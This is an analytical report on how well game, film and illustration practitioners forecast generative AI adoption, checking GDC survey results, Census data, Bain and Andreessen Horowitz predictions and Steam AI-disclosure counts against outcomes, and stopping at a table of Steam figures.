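# How well practitioners forecast generative AI adoption in games, film and illustration

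## What the forecasts claimed and how they can be checked

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code from a prompt. OpenAI brought it to a mass public with ChatGPT, a chatbot released in November 2022. Over the next two years, people who make games, films and illustrations for a living predicted how soon their colleagues would adopt it, how much labour it would save and who would lose work. Several predictions named a date in 2025 or 2026. As of December 2026, most of those dates have passed, so anyone can compare the predictions with what happened.

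These forecasters worked in the trades they made predictions about, which should have helped. Seven of their forecasts, or groups of forecasts, are specific enough to test whether it did. In order of due date, meaning the date by which the forecaster said something would happen, they are roughly as follows.

| Forecaster | Expectation | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Film and media firms in a US Census Bureau survey | Their own use of AI | Six months after each answer, from early 2024 |
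| Film directors | Films made entirely with generative AI | From 2025 |
| Game developers in an annual trade survey | Wider use, read off their stated interest | The 2025 and 2026 surveys |
| Entertainment executives surveyed by CVL Economics, a research firm | 203,800 disrupted jobs | 2026 |
| Jeffrey Katzenberg, co-founder of DreamWorks | 90% less labour in animation | Late 2026 |
| Game executives and investors | Fast uptake in game production | Varies, in part after 2026 |
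| Illustrators | Lost work | Mostly open-ended |

CVL Economics calls a job "disrupted" if AI affects enough of its tasks that an employer could consolidate, replace or eliminate it. Saying that a job will be disrupted is therefore a much weaker claim than saying it will be lost.

### Who was forecasting

These people all count as practitioners because they work in a creative business or run one, but their positions differ a lot. Executives decide whether to buy the tools and then have to justify the spending. Employed artists work with whatever the executives choose, and their jobs may be cut to save money if the tools work well. Freelancers have no employer to set a policy, but they notice at once when clients stop hiring them. Investors follow many studios from outside and have money at stake.

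Managers and workers already differ in how much they use generative AI and what they think of it. The Game Developers Conference (GDC), a yearly trade event, surveyed more than 2,300 people for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). Of those in upper management, 47% used generative AI in their jobs, against 29% in the lower ranks. Only 7% of all respondents thought the technology was having a positive impact on the industry, but 19% of executives did, while 64% of visual and technical artists called the impact negative. The pattern extends beyond games. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, cites research in which senior leaders expected bigger productivity gains from AI, and lower employment, than workers did. So when an executive's forecast differs from an artist's, much of the disagreement probably existed before they made the forecasts.

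### Capability, adoption, exposure and job loss

Forecasts about AI often confuse capability, adoption, exposure and job loss, which each need separate evidence. Capability is what a tool can do, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption is actual use at work. Exposure is a researcher's rating of how far AI could do a job's tasks. A forecaster who concludes from an impressive demonstration that a trade is finished is using evidence of capability to predict job loss.

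Studios may not adopt AI, and those that do may not save money. *Creative Disruption* (2026), Otis College's study of California's creative economy, included interviews with more than 20 people in visual effects, animation, editing and software. One art director's game studio used no AI, mainly because its fans were hostile to it. The director also found the tools not efficient enough at 2D art. The owner of a visual effects company described a television production that used AI but had 15 artists at workstations repairing its output, which the owner reckoned cancelled any saving.

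Exposure to AI has so far been a poor guide to job loss. The Otis researchers rated exposure in three ways, based on the tasks, activities and abilities a job involves. On all three ratings, the most exposed quarter of creative jobs grew faster than other jobs. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), covers the whole US labour market. It reports that unemployment since 2022 rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. AI may still be hurting the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs, according to the brief, and averages across all ages would hide much of that.

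The line between losing tasks and losing jobs is also less clear than the Otis report makes it seem. Its main finding is that AI replaces tasks, not workers. Yet one of its own interviewees, a video editor, had lost the budget for an assistant editor and heard about "great tools" instead. The assistant's job was lost even though nobody had automated the whole role.

### One studio, several adoption rates

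Most of the forecasts were about adoption, and the adoption rate depends on how the question defines it, even when everyone answers truthfully. In a hypothetical game studio with 40 employees, 12 use a chatbot in their own jobs, mostly to look things up, write emails and fix code. Two of those 12 also generate images that end up in the game. When asked about personal use, meaning use in the respondent's own job, 30% of the staff say yes. When asked about workplace use, meaning use by anyone in the company or department, 100% say yes if they are well informed. When asked about task-level use, in this case making game art, 5% say yes.

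If an industry has one 40-person firm where 12 people use generative AI and nine four-person studios where nobody does, 10% of its firms use the technology. But 53% of its 76 workers are at a firm that uses it, and 16% use it themselves.

Estimates of actual AI adoption vary widely. In the surveys Allen compared, at the end of 2025 about 18% of US firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted some kind of AI. Allen attributes most of the difference to what each survey counts, since large firms are the most likely to adopt AI and employ most workers. The figures also depend on how often people use AI. Only 12% of workers had used generative AI every day in the previous week.

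GDC's 2026 figures for generative AI in games are 36% for personal use and 52% for workplace use. Of the people who used the tools themselves, 19% generated assets with them, or about 7% of all respondents. Accurate GDC figures can therefore make generative AI look either common or marginal in game development. A forecast that "half the industry" will use AI by some year can be checked only if it specifies whether it means personal use, workplace use or a particular task such as generating assets.

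### What the evidence leaves out

Four kinds of evidence bear on the outcomes. Industry surveys question practitioners directly and are the only regular source on how artists and developers use the tools day to day, but their samples can be unrepresentative. In GDC's 2026 sample, 54% lived in the United States, 7% were consultants or independent contractors, and about 8% were full-time or part-time solo developers. GDC calls the sample far from representative of the global industry. It also changed its questions and widened its audience that year, and warns that reliable year-on-year comparisons won't be possible until 2027. The survey's margin of error of plus or minus three points doesn't account for any of these problems.

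People also hide their use of AI. A game designer told GDC that they kept quiet about theirs for fear of backlash, and a video editor told the Otis researchers that admitting it could make an editor look expendable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewed 125 creative professionals with an automated tool, and The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds* reports that many hid their use from colleagues. An anonymous questionnaire may still count these people when it asks about their own work, but it is less likely to count them when it asks their colleagues. Concealment therefore probably lowers workplace figures more than personal ones.

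Official firm surveys solve the sampling problem but have other limitations. According to the US Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the survey samples about 1.2 million businesses a year and contacts about 200,000 of them every two weeks. Its questions cover the past two weeks and the next six months, so it records both outcomes and forecasts. Participation is voluntary, and about 20,000 businesses responded per round in late 2025. The sample includes only businesses with employees, which excludes freelance illustrators who work alone. About one respondent in ten did not know whether their firm used AI.

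The Bureau's question has also changed. Until October 2025 it asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". In November, after a gap in the data caused by the federal shutdown, it asked about "any of its business functions". *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) shows that measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17% with no matching surge in real use. Even 17% may be low. Using European surveys that list specific AI technologies, the same economists had estimated that about 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025. Any firm's forecast that was made under the old question and came due under the new one would be checked against a different measure.

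Disclosures, the public statements that a work used generative AI, are the evidence closest to the finished product. For games, the main source is Steam, Valve's PC game store, which has required developers to declare generative AI on the store page since January 2024. The older wording of Valve's *Content Survey* covered any art, code or sound made with the help of AI tools. In January 2026, Valve narrowed the rule to separate content that ships with the game from efficiency gains behind the scenes (McGlynn 2026, *Valve softens Steam AI disclosure*). Developers no longer have to declare AI coding assistants, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules*.

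Developers fill in Steam's AI disclosure form themselves, so true use is likely higher than declared use. *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (Video Games Chronicle, 2025) gives the same caution. *Three years of AI on Steam* (2026), a count of 53,597 releases by the pseudonymous fragwyz, reports that some developers attached the label long after release, including 22% of those whose AI games earned significant revenue. It also notes that a game with one generated painting gets the same label as a game generated entirely by AI. For film, these sources include no comparable register, only what studios choose to disclose. According to Otis College, for example, Netflix told shareholders in 2026 that it was focusing its AI adoption on advertising and merchandising.

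Payroll statistics are the best-run of the four kinds of evidence, but possibly the most misleading for this subject. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics* programme counts jobs on employers' payrolls, so it counts a person with two jobs twice and leaves out unincorporated freelancers. That omission is large here. In the Bureau's *Special Effects Artists and Animators* profile, self-employed people held 62% of the 57,100 US jobs in 2024, while film and video companies employed 12%, or about 6,900 people. The Bureau's *Craft and Fine Artists* profile, which includes illustrators, gives a self-employed share of 58% of 53,400 jobs in 2025. If a freelance illustrator's commissions fall from ten a year to four, the payroll count does not change, even though this is the harm that illustrators forecast.

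The choice of starting date is a smaller problem. The Bureau does not count workers who are on strike for a whole pay period, and Hollywood's writers and actors both struck in 2023. A comparison that starts in the middle of those strikes makes later film employment look better than it should.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so it makes sense to score its direction, size, date and cause separately. Direction is whether the outcome moved the way the forecaster said, size is how far it moved, date is when it moved, and cause is whether generative AI was responsible. Each gets one of five marks: too high, too low, about right, not yet due, or impossible to score. "Too high" means the forecaster expected more from generative AI than it delivered or, for a date, expected the change too soon. "About right" means the error is within the measure's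 uncertainty.

Suppose a studio head says in 2023 that generative AI will halve an art team of 20 by the end of 2025. By then the team has 14 people, and the other six left because a publisher cancelled a game. The forecast was about right on direction, but the team shrank by 30% instead of 50%, so the halving did not happen by the deadline. The forecast also overstated AI's role, since the cancellation caused the departures. Scoring direction, size, date and cause together would make the forecast look half right, even though it was wrong about AI and came close on headcount only by luck.

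Whether AI caused the layoffs is the hardest point to settle. When GDC asked people who had been through layoffs what reasons their companies gave, 43% cited restructuring, the most common answer, and fewer than one in ten cited automation or AI. But company explanations are weak evidence in either direction. An employer may prefer not to mention AI to a workforce hostile to it, and SIEPR notes that economists and industry leaders suspect some firms of blaming AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

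Statistical methods can only partly show whether AI caused job losses. California lost about 114,000 creative jobs, or 14%, between late 2022 and 2025. The Otis researchers found that about half the change matched national and industry trends and about half was specific to California. But if AI were cutting jobs in an industry nationwide, those cuts would be part of the industry trend, so this split alone cannot rule out AI as a cause. The researchers' comparison of jobs exposed and not exposed to AI is better evidence.

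### Forecasts nobody stated outright

Some practitioners never gave a number for the future. They said what they were doing and what they meant to do, and an implied forecast is the prediction that follows if they all carry it out. Say that 30% of the people in a survey use generative AI and another 20% plan to. The implied forecast is 50%. If a later survey finds 36%, use has risen by 6 points out of the 20 that were on offer, so the conversion rate is 6/20, or 30%. In general:

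conversion rate = (later use − earlier use) ÷ share who had said they planned or wanted to adopt

This is a net figure, so it would also be 30% if eleven people in a hundred had started and five had given up. It can fall below zero if enough users quit, and it can exceed 100% if people with no plans take up the tools. The calculation also depends on the two surveys having asked similar people similar questions, which GDC's 2026 changes put in doubt. The wording of the original answer matters too, because being interested in a tool is much weaker than planning to use it.

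The Census Bureau's survey forecasts can be checked directly. Firms report whether they expect to be using AI during the next six months, and firms that already use it answer too, so the expected share can be compared with the share that later report using it. In early 2025, around 9% of US firms overall expected to be using AI within six months and, according to Allen, actual use at the end of June was in line with that.

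## Game developers' expectations in the GDC surveys, 2024 to 2026

In 2024, GDC asked game developers whether their workplaces used generative AI tools and, where they didn't, whether there was any interest. It did not ask whether they expected to be using the tools six months later, as the Census Bureau asks firms, but the answers are enough for an implied forecast. That forecast can be checked against the three editions GDC has published since, in 2025, January 2026 and November 2026, the last after it moved the release from the start of the year to the end.

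### Who answers the survey

The *State of the Game Industry* is a survey of people who work in and around games, run by GDC's organisers and the research firm Omdia. GDC's *2024 State of the Game Industry* (2024) had over 3,000 respondents. Of these, 32% worked at independent studios, 18% at AAA studios (those with the biggest budgets) and 11% at AA studios, the tier below. Respondents could choose several job roles. About a third chose game design and a third programming, but 20% chose business and finance, and 13% chose community, marketing or public relations. GDC called all of them developers, which is a broad use of the term.

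Most respondents to the GDC surveys live in the United States. Of the more than 3,000 people covered by GDC's *2025 State of the Game Industry* (2025), 58% lived in the US, 7% in the United Kingdom and 6% in Canada, and no other country had more than 3%. GDC explains that the conference takes place in the US and that its attendees tend to make up most of the respondents. In January 2026 the US share fell to 54%. *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the organisers wanted a more global sample for the November edition and got more than 2,600 respondents from 69 countries. But about 63% of them lived in the US, according to GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year*, which is a larger share than in January.

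The tilt toward US respondents probably doesn't distort the overall rate of AI use much. In November, 40% of all respondents and 44% of those outside the US used generative AI in their jobs, which implies about 38% among Americans. With January's mix of countries, the overall rate would have been less than a point higher. But this adjustment relies on the respondents GDC reached outside the US. China and Japan each supplied about 1% of the January sample, and a few dozen people can't represent either country's industry.

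### What developers said in 2024

GDC asked whether generative AI tools were "being used at your company or department". In 2024, 31% of respondents said they used the tools themselves, and 18% said they didn't but some colleagues did. Another 15% said no, but "we're interested", and 23% said "we have no interest". The remaining 13% didn't know or gave another answer.

GDC also asked for one outright forecast, of the impact generative AI will have on the game industry. Among respondents, 21% expected a positive impact, 57% mixed, 18% negative and 1% none.

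| Share of respondents | 2024 | 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the tools themselves | 31% | 36% | 36% |
| Don't, but colleagues do | 18% | 16% | Not an option |
| Workplace use | 49% | 52% | 52% |
| No use at work, but interested | 15% | 9% | Not an option |
| No use at work and no interest | 23% | 27% | Not an option |
| Company has a policy on the tools | 51% | 64% | 78% |
| Impact on the industry: positive | 21% | 13% | 7% |
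| Impact on the industry: mixed | 57% | 51% | 30% |
| Impact on the industry: negative | 18% | 30% | 52% |

### An implied 64%, and an actual 52%

If every interested workplace had adopted the tools, workplace use would have risen 15 points, from 49% to 64%. It was 52% a year later and still 52% in January 2026, a rise of 3 of the possible 15 points, for a conversion rate of 20%.

The 2025 figure is the better check on the forecast because GDC asked the same question, offered the same answers and surveyed a similar group. GDC gives the 2025 survey a margin of error of plus or minus two points. If the 2024 survey had the same margin, the margin on the difference is about 2.8 points, only slightly smaller than the measured gain. The true gain could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly six points, and the conversion rate anywhere from about zero to 40%. Even at 40%, the forecast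 was too high.

A no-change baseline, a forecast that the present figure will stay the same, would have been more accurate than the forecasts implied by developers' answers in both years. In 2024 the baseline forecast for 2025 was 49% workplace use, three points too low, while the implied forecast was 12 points too high. The 2025 answers implied 61% (52 + 9), but the January 2026 figure was still 52%.

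Much of the interest seems to have gone away without turning into use. Between 2024 and 2025 the share of people at interested workplaces fell by six points, while workplace use rose by three. GDC questions different people each year, so nobody can follow individual studios, but new adoption can explain only half of that fall unless a good many workplaces gave up the tools at the same time. The share with no interest rose too, from 23% to 27%. (GDC's 2025 report calls this a nine-point increase, which doesn't match its own 2024 figure. It may have subtracted the wrong line, since 18% was the share whose colleagues used the tools.)

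Developers' personal use of generative AI grew by five points between 2024 and 2025, faster than workplace use. The share who didn't use the tools themselves but had colleagues who did fell by two points that year, so some of the new users were probably joining colleagues who had already started.

Developers who said they were "interested" in generative AI did not necessarily plan to use it. In the January 2026 edition, the owner of an established Norwegian studio said the studio might be interested once it had scaled up, if the tools were ethically sourced, practical, not a distraction from development, and likely to still exist in five years. Someone with that view could honestly have ticked "interested" in 2024, and a forecast that treated the answer as a plan would have counted the studio as a future user.

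### How GDC changed the survey

GDC warns with good reason against comparing the January 2026 results with earlier years. For the 2026 survey, it sent different versions of the questionnaire to different professions and made a point of reaching marketers, executives and investors. The "2026" figure also probably reflects late 2025 more than 2026, because GDC opened the survey before Valve announced its Steam Machine, a small gaming PC, in November 2025, and published the results in January.

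One of the changes, to how GDC asked about workplace use, matters a lot for the 64% forecast. Up to 2025, a single question covered personal and workplace use, so anyone who ticked "I use them" counted as working somewhere that used the tools. In January 2026, GDC asked about the two separately, and the workplace question offered only yes, no and unsure.

Non-users were 64% of the January sample, and 35% of them said their company used generative AI, which contributes about 22 points to the 52% total. The other 30 points must come from users, who were 36% of the sample, so nearly one user in five did not say that their company used generative AI. Some of them probably work alone or are between jobs. Others may use a chatbot on their own account and not count that as company use.

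The old question would have counted all of these people, making workplace use about 58% (36 + 22) and the conversion rate about 60% instead of 20%. These figures are rough because they assume that GDC put both questions to the same people, and GDC had customised the questionnaire. But they suggest that the implied forecast may have been six points too high by 2026, not 12 as in the published numbers.

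### Studios and everyone else

Widening the sample matters because respondents at game studios use generative AI much less than those at publishers, support companies and marketing or PR firms. In January 2026, 30% of the studio group used the tools in their jobs, against 58% of the other group. The overall figure of 36%, which also includes freelancers and others, therefore depends on the mix of respondents. A sample with 90% of its respondents at studios and 10% in the other group would show 33% personal use, while a 70/30 split would show 38%, even if nobody had changed how they work. That difference is as large as the whole rise from 2024 to 2025.

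In the 2024 report, 37% of people at independent studios used the tools, compared with 21% at AAA and AA studios. Weighting these by the number of respondents gives roughly 29% for studios alone. If that is right, use inside game studios went from 29% to 30% in two years, and nearly all the growth in the headline figure came from outside them.

The studio category also changed. Solo developers made up 18% of respondents in 2024 and 21% in 2025. The 2024 list of company types had no entry for them, so many presumably ticked "indie studio". In January 2026 GDC gave them their own category, and 8% of respondents chose it. If solo developers use AI more than studio staff do, taking them out would have lowered the studio rate and hidden some growth. One reason to think they do is that a solo developer in Washington state told GDC that competing on a limited budget was impossible without some AI,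 though that developer refused to use AI output as game assets.

The breakdown by job shows the same pattern as the one by employer. Personal use of generative AI in business and finance rose from 44% in 2024 to 51% in 2025. In January 2026, GDC reported 58% for business professionals, a similar but not identical group. Between 2024 and 2025, use rose from 33% to 41% in production and team management and fell from 41% to 39% in community, marketing and PR. Use in 2024 was much lower among people who make the games, at 25% for programmers, 21% for game designers, 16% for visual artists and 13% for writers.

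Other industry surveys give very different figures, again because they sample different groups. Outlook Respawn's *Survey Indicates Falling Generative AI Use Among Game Developers* (2026) describes a survey in which use by developers fell from 36% in 2025 to 29% in 2026. It also cites figures of 51% for game companies in Japan and 87% for the use of AI agents in a study that Google commissioned. The Japanese figure is higher partly because a company can count as a user even if only one employee uses AI. Because Google sells AI, its figure deserves the least weight as a guide to ordinary studios.

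The November 2026 edition is the first that can reasonably be compared with another under the new design. Personal use rose from 36% in January to 40%. The January figure has a margin of error of three points, and the November figure probably has a similar one, so a four-point rise is about the smallest change such a survey can detect. More of the users may now be serious ones, however. *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that 57% of them use the tools every day, which is about 23% of all respondents.

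Respondents aged 45 and over account for a good part of the rise. Their use of generative AI rose eight points in a year to 54%, according to the Taiwanese news report *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI* (林, 2026). They made up 22% of the January sample, so if their share stayed the same, they contributed nearly two of the four points. Older respondents are also more likely to hold business roles, so their increase may again reflect the split between makers and managers.

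### The change of mood

In 2024 optimists about generative AI outnumbered pessimists by 21% to 18%. Pessimists led by 17 points in 2025 and by 45 points in January 2026. GDC prints the pessimists' percentages for all three years side by side, though it otherwise avoids comparing January 2026 with earlier years.

In 2025, GDC changed its question from the impact generative AI *will* have to the impact it *is having*. People can expect a technology to do good eventually and still dislike what it is doing now, so the new wording may explain some of the drop between 2024 and 2025. It can't explain the jump from 30% to 52% a year later, because GDC used the same tense both times.

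The wider sample can't easily explain the jump either. Executives and people in business operations were much more likely than others to call the impact positive, and GDC had made a deliberate effort to include more of them. That should have made the responses more favorable to AI, but they were far more negative.

Programmers made the clearest forecasting error. In 2024 they were among the groups most likely to expect a positive impact, along with business and marketing people, but by January 2026, 59% of them thought the impact was negative. Writers and visual artists had been more likely to expect harm from the start, and their view became more negative. In January 2026, 63% of people in design and narrative called the impact negative. The surveys measure opinion, not actual harm, but respondents were judging the impact they had earlier predicted, and they had become much less happy with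 it.

Layoffs may not explain developers' concerns about generative AI. The industry was shedding workers throughout, but in 2025 GDC found that people who had lost a job in the past year were no more likely than others to have such concerns. The complaints it collected that year were mainly about stolen intellectual property, energy use and the quality of the output. In 2024, 84% of developers were already somewhat or very concerned about the ethics of using these tools, but only 18% expected the overall impact to be negative. Many apparently thought the benefits would make up for the problems.

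Developers' opinion of generative AI has probably stopped getting worse. In November 2026, 55% called its impact negative, 35% mixed and 8% positive, according to GamesRadar+. The negative share was 52% in January, but 11% of January's respondents chose none of these answers, compared with 2% in November. Among those who chose one, the negative share went from 58% to 56%. Several people also told GDC in November that they were worried about losing their skills, a concern GDC describes as new that year.

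### Rules, pressure and secrecy

The share of respondents whose companies had some policy on generative AI rose from 51% in 2024 to 64% in 2025 and 78% in January 2026. The 2024 survey included no question about what developers expected their employers to allow.

The total share of respondents whose companies have a policy is not very informative by itself, because a policy can ban the tools, require them or do something in between. In 2024 the 51% consisted of 30% whose companies made the tools optional, 12% whose companies banned them, 7% who could use only certain tools and 2% who had to use them. By January 2026 the share with optional use had fallen to 28%. The share limited to certain tools had tripled to 22%, and 6% could use only their company's own tools. Bans had risen to 16%, with all of the increase coming by 2025, and requirements had risen to 6%.

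The combined share for policies that allow at least some use of generative AI tools rose from 39% in 2024 to 62% in January 2026, while personal use rose by only five points. Many people who may use the tools choose not to, so a lack of permission does not seem to have held most people back. A design consultant in Washington state told GDC that a teammate who suggests generative AI can be assumed to have been assimilated by the alien in the horror film The Thing.

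Some developers use generative AI because they have no choice. A senior artist in Ukraine wrote, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." GamesRadar+ also mentions a small group who told GDC that they didn't want to use the tools at work but had to. 林 reports that in the November edition, 27% of people at AAA studios felt encouraged or pressured to use generative AI, compared with 9% at independents.

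The conversion rate assumes that adopters were interested first, but people ordered to use a tool may have been among the 23% who had no interest in 2024. If some of the three-point gain came from orders, the share of interested workplaces that converted was even lower than one in five.

Secrecy has the opposite effect, because respondents can't report AI use that their colleagues hide. A Californian game designer wrote, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash". A marketing manager in Canada admitted to being outspokenly against AI while using ChatGPT to try out marketing ideas. In January 2026, 13% of respondents were unsure whether their company used the tools, up from 7% a year earlier. If secrecy has grown along with the hostility, true workplace use is higher than 52% and the implied forecast was somewhat more accurate than it seems.

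### Scoring the forecast

The implied forecast was about right on direction. Workplace use rose slightly, and personal use rose from 31% to 40% between the 2024 and November 2026 editions.

The forecast was too high by 12 points in 2025. For January 2026 the error was six to 12 points, depending on how one counts people who use generative AI but don't consider their company a user. The explicit forecast of 2024, in which most respondents expected a mixed impact and optimists slightly outnumbered pessimists, was also too optimistic if judged by respondents' own later opinions.

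The date is also too early, though this criticism is somewhat unfair to developers. They told GDC they were interested in generative AI but never said when they would act on it. The calculation sets the 2025 and 2026 surveys as deadlines, so an interested studio that waits until 2028 would not contradict its answer.

Forecasts about the causes of adoption cannot be scored, because GDC did not ask why workplaces did or did not adopt generative AI tools. The rise in use is also small enough that a change in who responded could explain much of it.

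## Game executives' and investors' forecasts, checked against studio use and Steam disclosures

The developers who answered GDC's surveys never estimated how much of their work generative AI would one day do, but some of the people who run and finance studios did. In September 2023, the consultancy Bain & Company reported that gaming executives expected the technology to contribute to more than half of game development within five to ten years. In November 2022, two investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had predicted many more games, some of them from studios of one or two people. Bain's forecast has a deadline but doesn't define what "more than half" measures. The investors' claims are easier to interpret but have no deadlines.

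### What the executives told Bain

Bain's *Generative AI will contribute to more than half of video game development*, a press release dated 14 September 2023, forecasts this within five to ten years, or between September 2028 and September 2033. Bain questioned 25 executives from around the world. Apart from the headline forecast, their answers were fairly cautious. Only 20% thought generative AI would reduce development costs, and 60% expected no significant effect on talent, meaning they didn't think it would ease the shortage of skilled staff the industry was complaining about. Most did expect better games and faster delivery.

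With 25 respondents, 20% is five people and 60% is fifteen. Bain's longer version, *How Will Generative AI Change the Video Game Industry?*, reports that only 10% of the executives are moderately or extremely concerned about the rise of generative AI. That would be two and a half people, so Bain either rounded the figure or didn't get an answer from everyone. Even if the 25 had been a random sample of gaming executives, the true share expecting lower costs could have been from about 9% to 39%. Bain gave percentages for the answers on cost and talent but credited the "more than half" forecast only to executives, so it's unclear how many of the 25 held that view.

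In 2023 studios were using generative AI mostly in preproduction (planning and concept art). Bain's example was Blizzard Diffusion, an image generator that Blizzard Entertainment had trained on its own games. The executives expected use to spread into production and beyond, and Bain picked out four areas: stories and computer-controlled characters, game assets, new content for games already on sale, and tools for players to make their own content. Bain's list left out programming, which is a large part of making a game.

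### Why "half of development" has no agreed measure

Bain used three different verbs for the same forecast. The press release says generative AI will "support" more than half of development, the headline uses "contribute to", and the summary of the longer version says it "could manage" more than half. Managing that much of a project is a far larger role than supporting it.

Suppose a game takes 10,000 hours of work: 4,000 on art, 3,000 on programming, 1,500 on testing, 1,000 on design and writing, and 500 on sound. The programmers keep a coding assistant open the whole time, and it writes a third of their code. The artists spend 300 hours making rough sketches with an image generator, and the designers spend 200 hours brainstorming with a chatbot. Nobody in testing or sound uses AI.

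Generative AI contributes to three of the five kinds of work in this project, or 60%. People use it in 3,500 of the 10,000 hours, or 35%. If a third of the code represents 1,000 hours of programming, AI has done about 10% of the development. The studio has therefore already reached the level Bain forecast when measured by the kinds of work that use AI, but it is far below that level when measured by the amount of work AI has done.

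The only measures with regular data are the share of game workers who use the tools, from GDC, and the share of finished games with AI-generated content, from Steam. Neither is a good stand-in for the amount of work AI does.

### What the investors predicted

Gwertzman and Soslow (2022), in *The Generative AI Revolution in Games*, made their predictions about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some are too vague to check, such as the prediction that skill with AI tools will become marketable. Five claims are more concrete:

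- Studios with only one or two employees will release more commercially viable games.
- The number of games released each year will rise.
- New kinds of game will appear that depend on AI generating content during play.
- Content will become much cheaper, and in some cases practically free.
- AI will disrupt programming less than art, at least at first.

They gave no dates or amounts for any of these. Their evidence for savings was a few anecdotes about concept art. One developer told them that an image that used to take three weeks now took an hour, which they called a 120-to-1 reduction. Elsewhere in the essay, an anonymous studio spends a day on an image that used to take up to three weeks, which is closer to 15-to-1. They expected similar savings across the whole production process, although concept art is an unusually easy case because a sketch doesn't have to work inside a game. They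 didn't think artists were in danger of being replaced.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in generative AI for games, according to The Decoder's *Gaming executives embrace AI tools with open arms* (2023), so it had a financial stake in these predictions. In the firm's June 2023 survey of studios, 64% planned to train or fine-tune AI models on their own data. In another essay, the firm reported that 61% of studios planned to experiment with AI-driven NPCs. Lu and Guo (2023), in *The Generative AI Revolution will Enable Anyone to Create Games*, went further than their colleagues and predicted "millions of new game-makers" in the coming years.

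### What game workers use the tools for

In GDC's January 2026 survey, 36% of respondents used generative AI in their jobs. The survey asked those users what they did with it, so multiplying the percentage who gave each answer by 36% gives the share of all respondents.

| Task | Share of AI users | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Research and brainstorming | 81% | 29% |
| Emails, scheduling and other daily tasks | 47% | 17% |
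| Code assistance | 47% | 17% |
| Prototyping | 35% | 13% |
| Testing and debugging | 22% | 8% |
| Marketing content | 20% | 7% |
| Generating assets | 19% | 7% |
| Procedural generation | 10% | 4% |
| Player-facing features | 5% | 2% |

Fewer than a third of respondents use generative AI for any single task. The most common task, research and brainstorming, belongs largely to the planning stage, where Bain found most of the use in 2023. An audio director in New York told GDC that at their studio "none of the gen AI survives" to a stage where players experience it.

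These figures probably understate use within each trade, because most people in games don't write code or draw. Visual and technical artists were 16% of the sample and programmers 17%. If only artists generated assets, the 7% of the sample who did so would be more than 40% of artists. Designers and marketers make images too, so the true rate among artists must be lower, but GDC published the task figures only for all users together. The table also counts people, not output, so a technical artist who generates thousands of textures counts the same as a colleague who asks a chatbot for a synonym.

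Code assistance is the clearest case of generative AI moving from planning into production, and neither forecast anticipated this. Gwertzman and Soslow argued that AI would raise programmers' productivity less than artists' because generated code needs more testing and checking than generated art. That was reasonable in 2022, but by late 2025 AI users in games were more than twice as likely to use it for code as for assets. ChatGPT was also far more popular than any image generator, with 74% of users compared with 17% for Midjourney. More use doesn't prove more disruption, since an artist who rarely uses the tools could still save more time than a programmer who uses them every day. But if image tools saved artists close to 119 hours out of 120, many more artists would probably use them despite their objections.

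Studios' plans for AI characters have mostly not shown up in games yet. In Andreessen Horowitz's survey, 61% of studios planned to experiment with them, but only 2% of GDC's respondents used generative AI for player-facing features of any kind. The surveys cover different groups, and an experiment needn't end up in a game, so a conversion rate calculated from these figures would mean little. Studios may have followed through more often on plans to train custom models. Among GDC's AI users, 21% used internal or proprietary tools, rising to 30% at AAA studios, although an internal tool can simply be a company's own interface to another company's model.

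### What developers must declare on Steam

Steam's disclosure rule provides the second check. Valve had previously rejected some games with AI-generated content. TechPowerUp described a small developer who complained that Valve had repeatedly rejected a game because it contained material that looked AI-generated and the developer didn't hold the necessary rights. Valve announced the new policy on 10 January 2024 and said it wanted to ship as many games as possible (TechRadar, 2024). Counts that start in January 2024 therefore start unusually low, and some of the early growth came from Valve accepting games it would have rejected before.

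The rule separates pre-generated content, which is anything developers make with AI tools during development, from live-generated content, which AI produces as people play. For live-generated content, Valve also asks developers what guardrails stop the AI from producing illegal material, and it does not allow any live-generated sexual content in adult-only games. Valve's reviewers compare the developer's answers with the game before release. After approval, developers have to contact Steam support to change an answer.

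The January 2026 rewrite of Steam's AI disclosure rule dropped behind-the-scenes efficiency tools and spelled out that the rule covers material outside the game. PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see* lists the store page, community assets and marketing materials. A developer therefore has to declare AI used only for a store banner, but not an assistant that wrote most of the code. The first change should lower the number of disclosures and the second should raise it, but nobody has measured which effect is larger. The form quoted by GosuGamers also names narrative and localisation, so McFerran (2026), in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*, is too narrow in describing the current rule as covering only visual and audio content.

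### How many games declare AI

Three counts of Steam AI disclosures are available for 2026. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it* uses data up to 1 December from SteamDB, a site that tracks Steam. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* is a live tally from another database. 松本 (2026), in *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*, describes a Reddit user's count of about 63,600 releases from January 2024 to the end of October 2026.

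| Year of release | Releases (SteamDB) | Declaring AI (SteamDB) | Share, SteamDB | Share, GaugeDB | Share, Reddit count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% | 11% | 13% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% | 20% | 24% |
| 2026 so far | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% | 41% | 40% |

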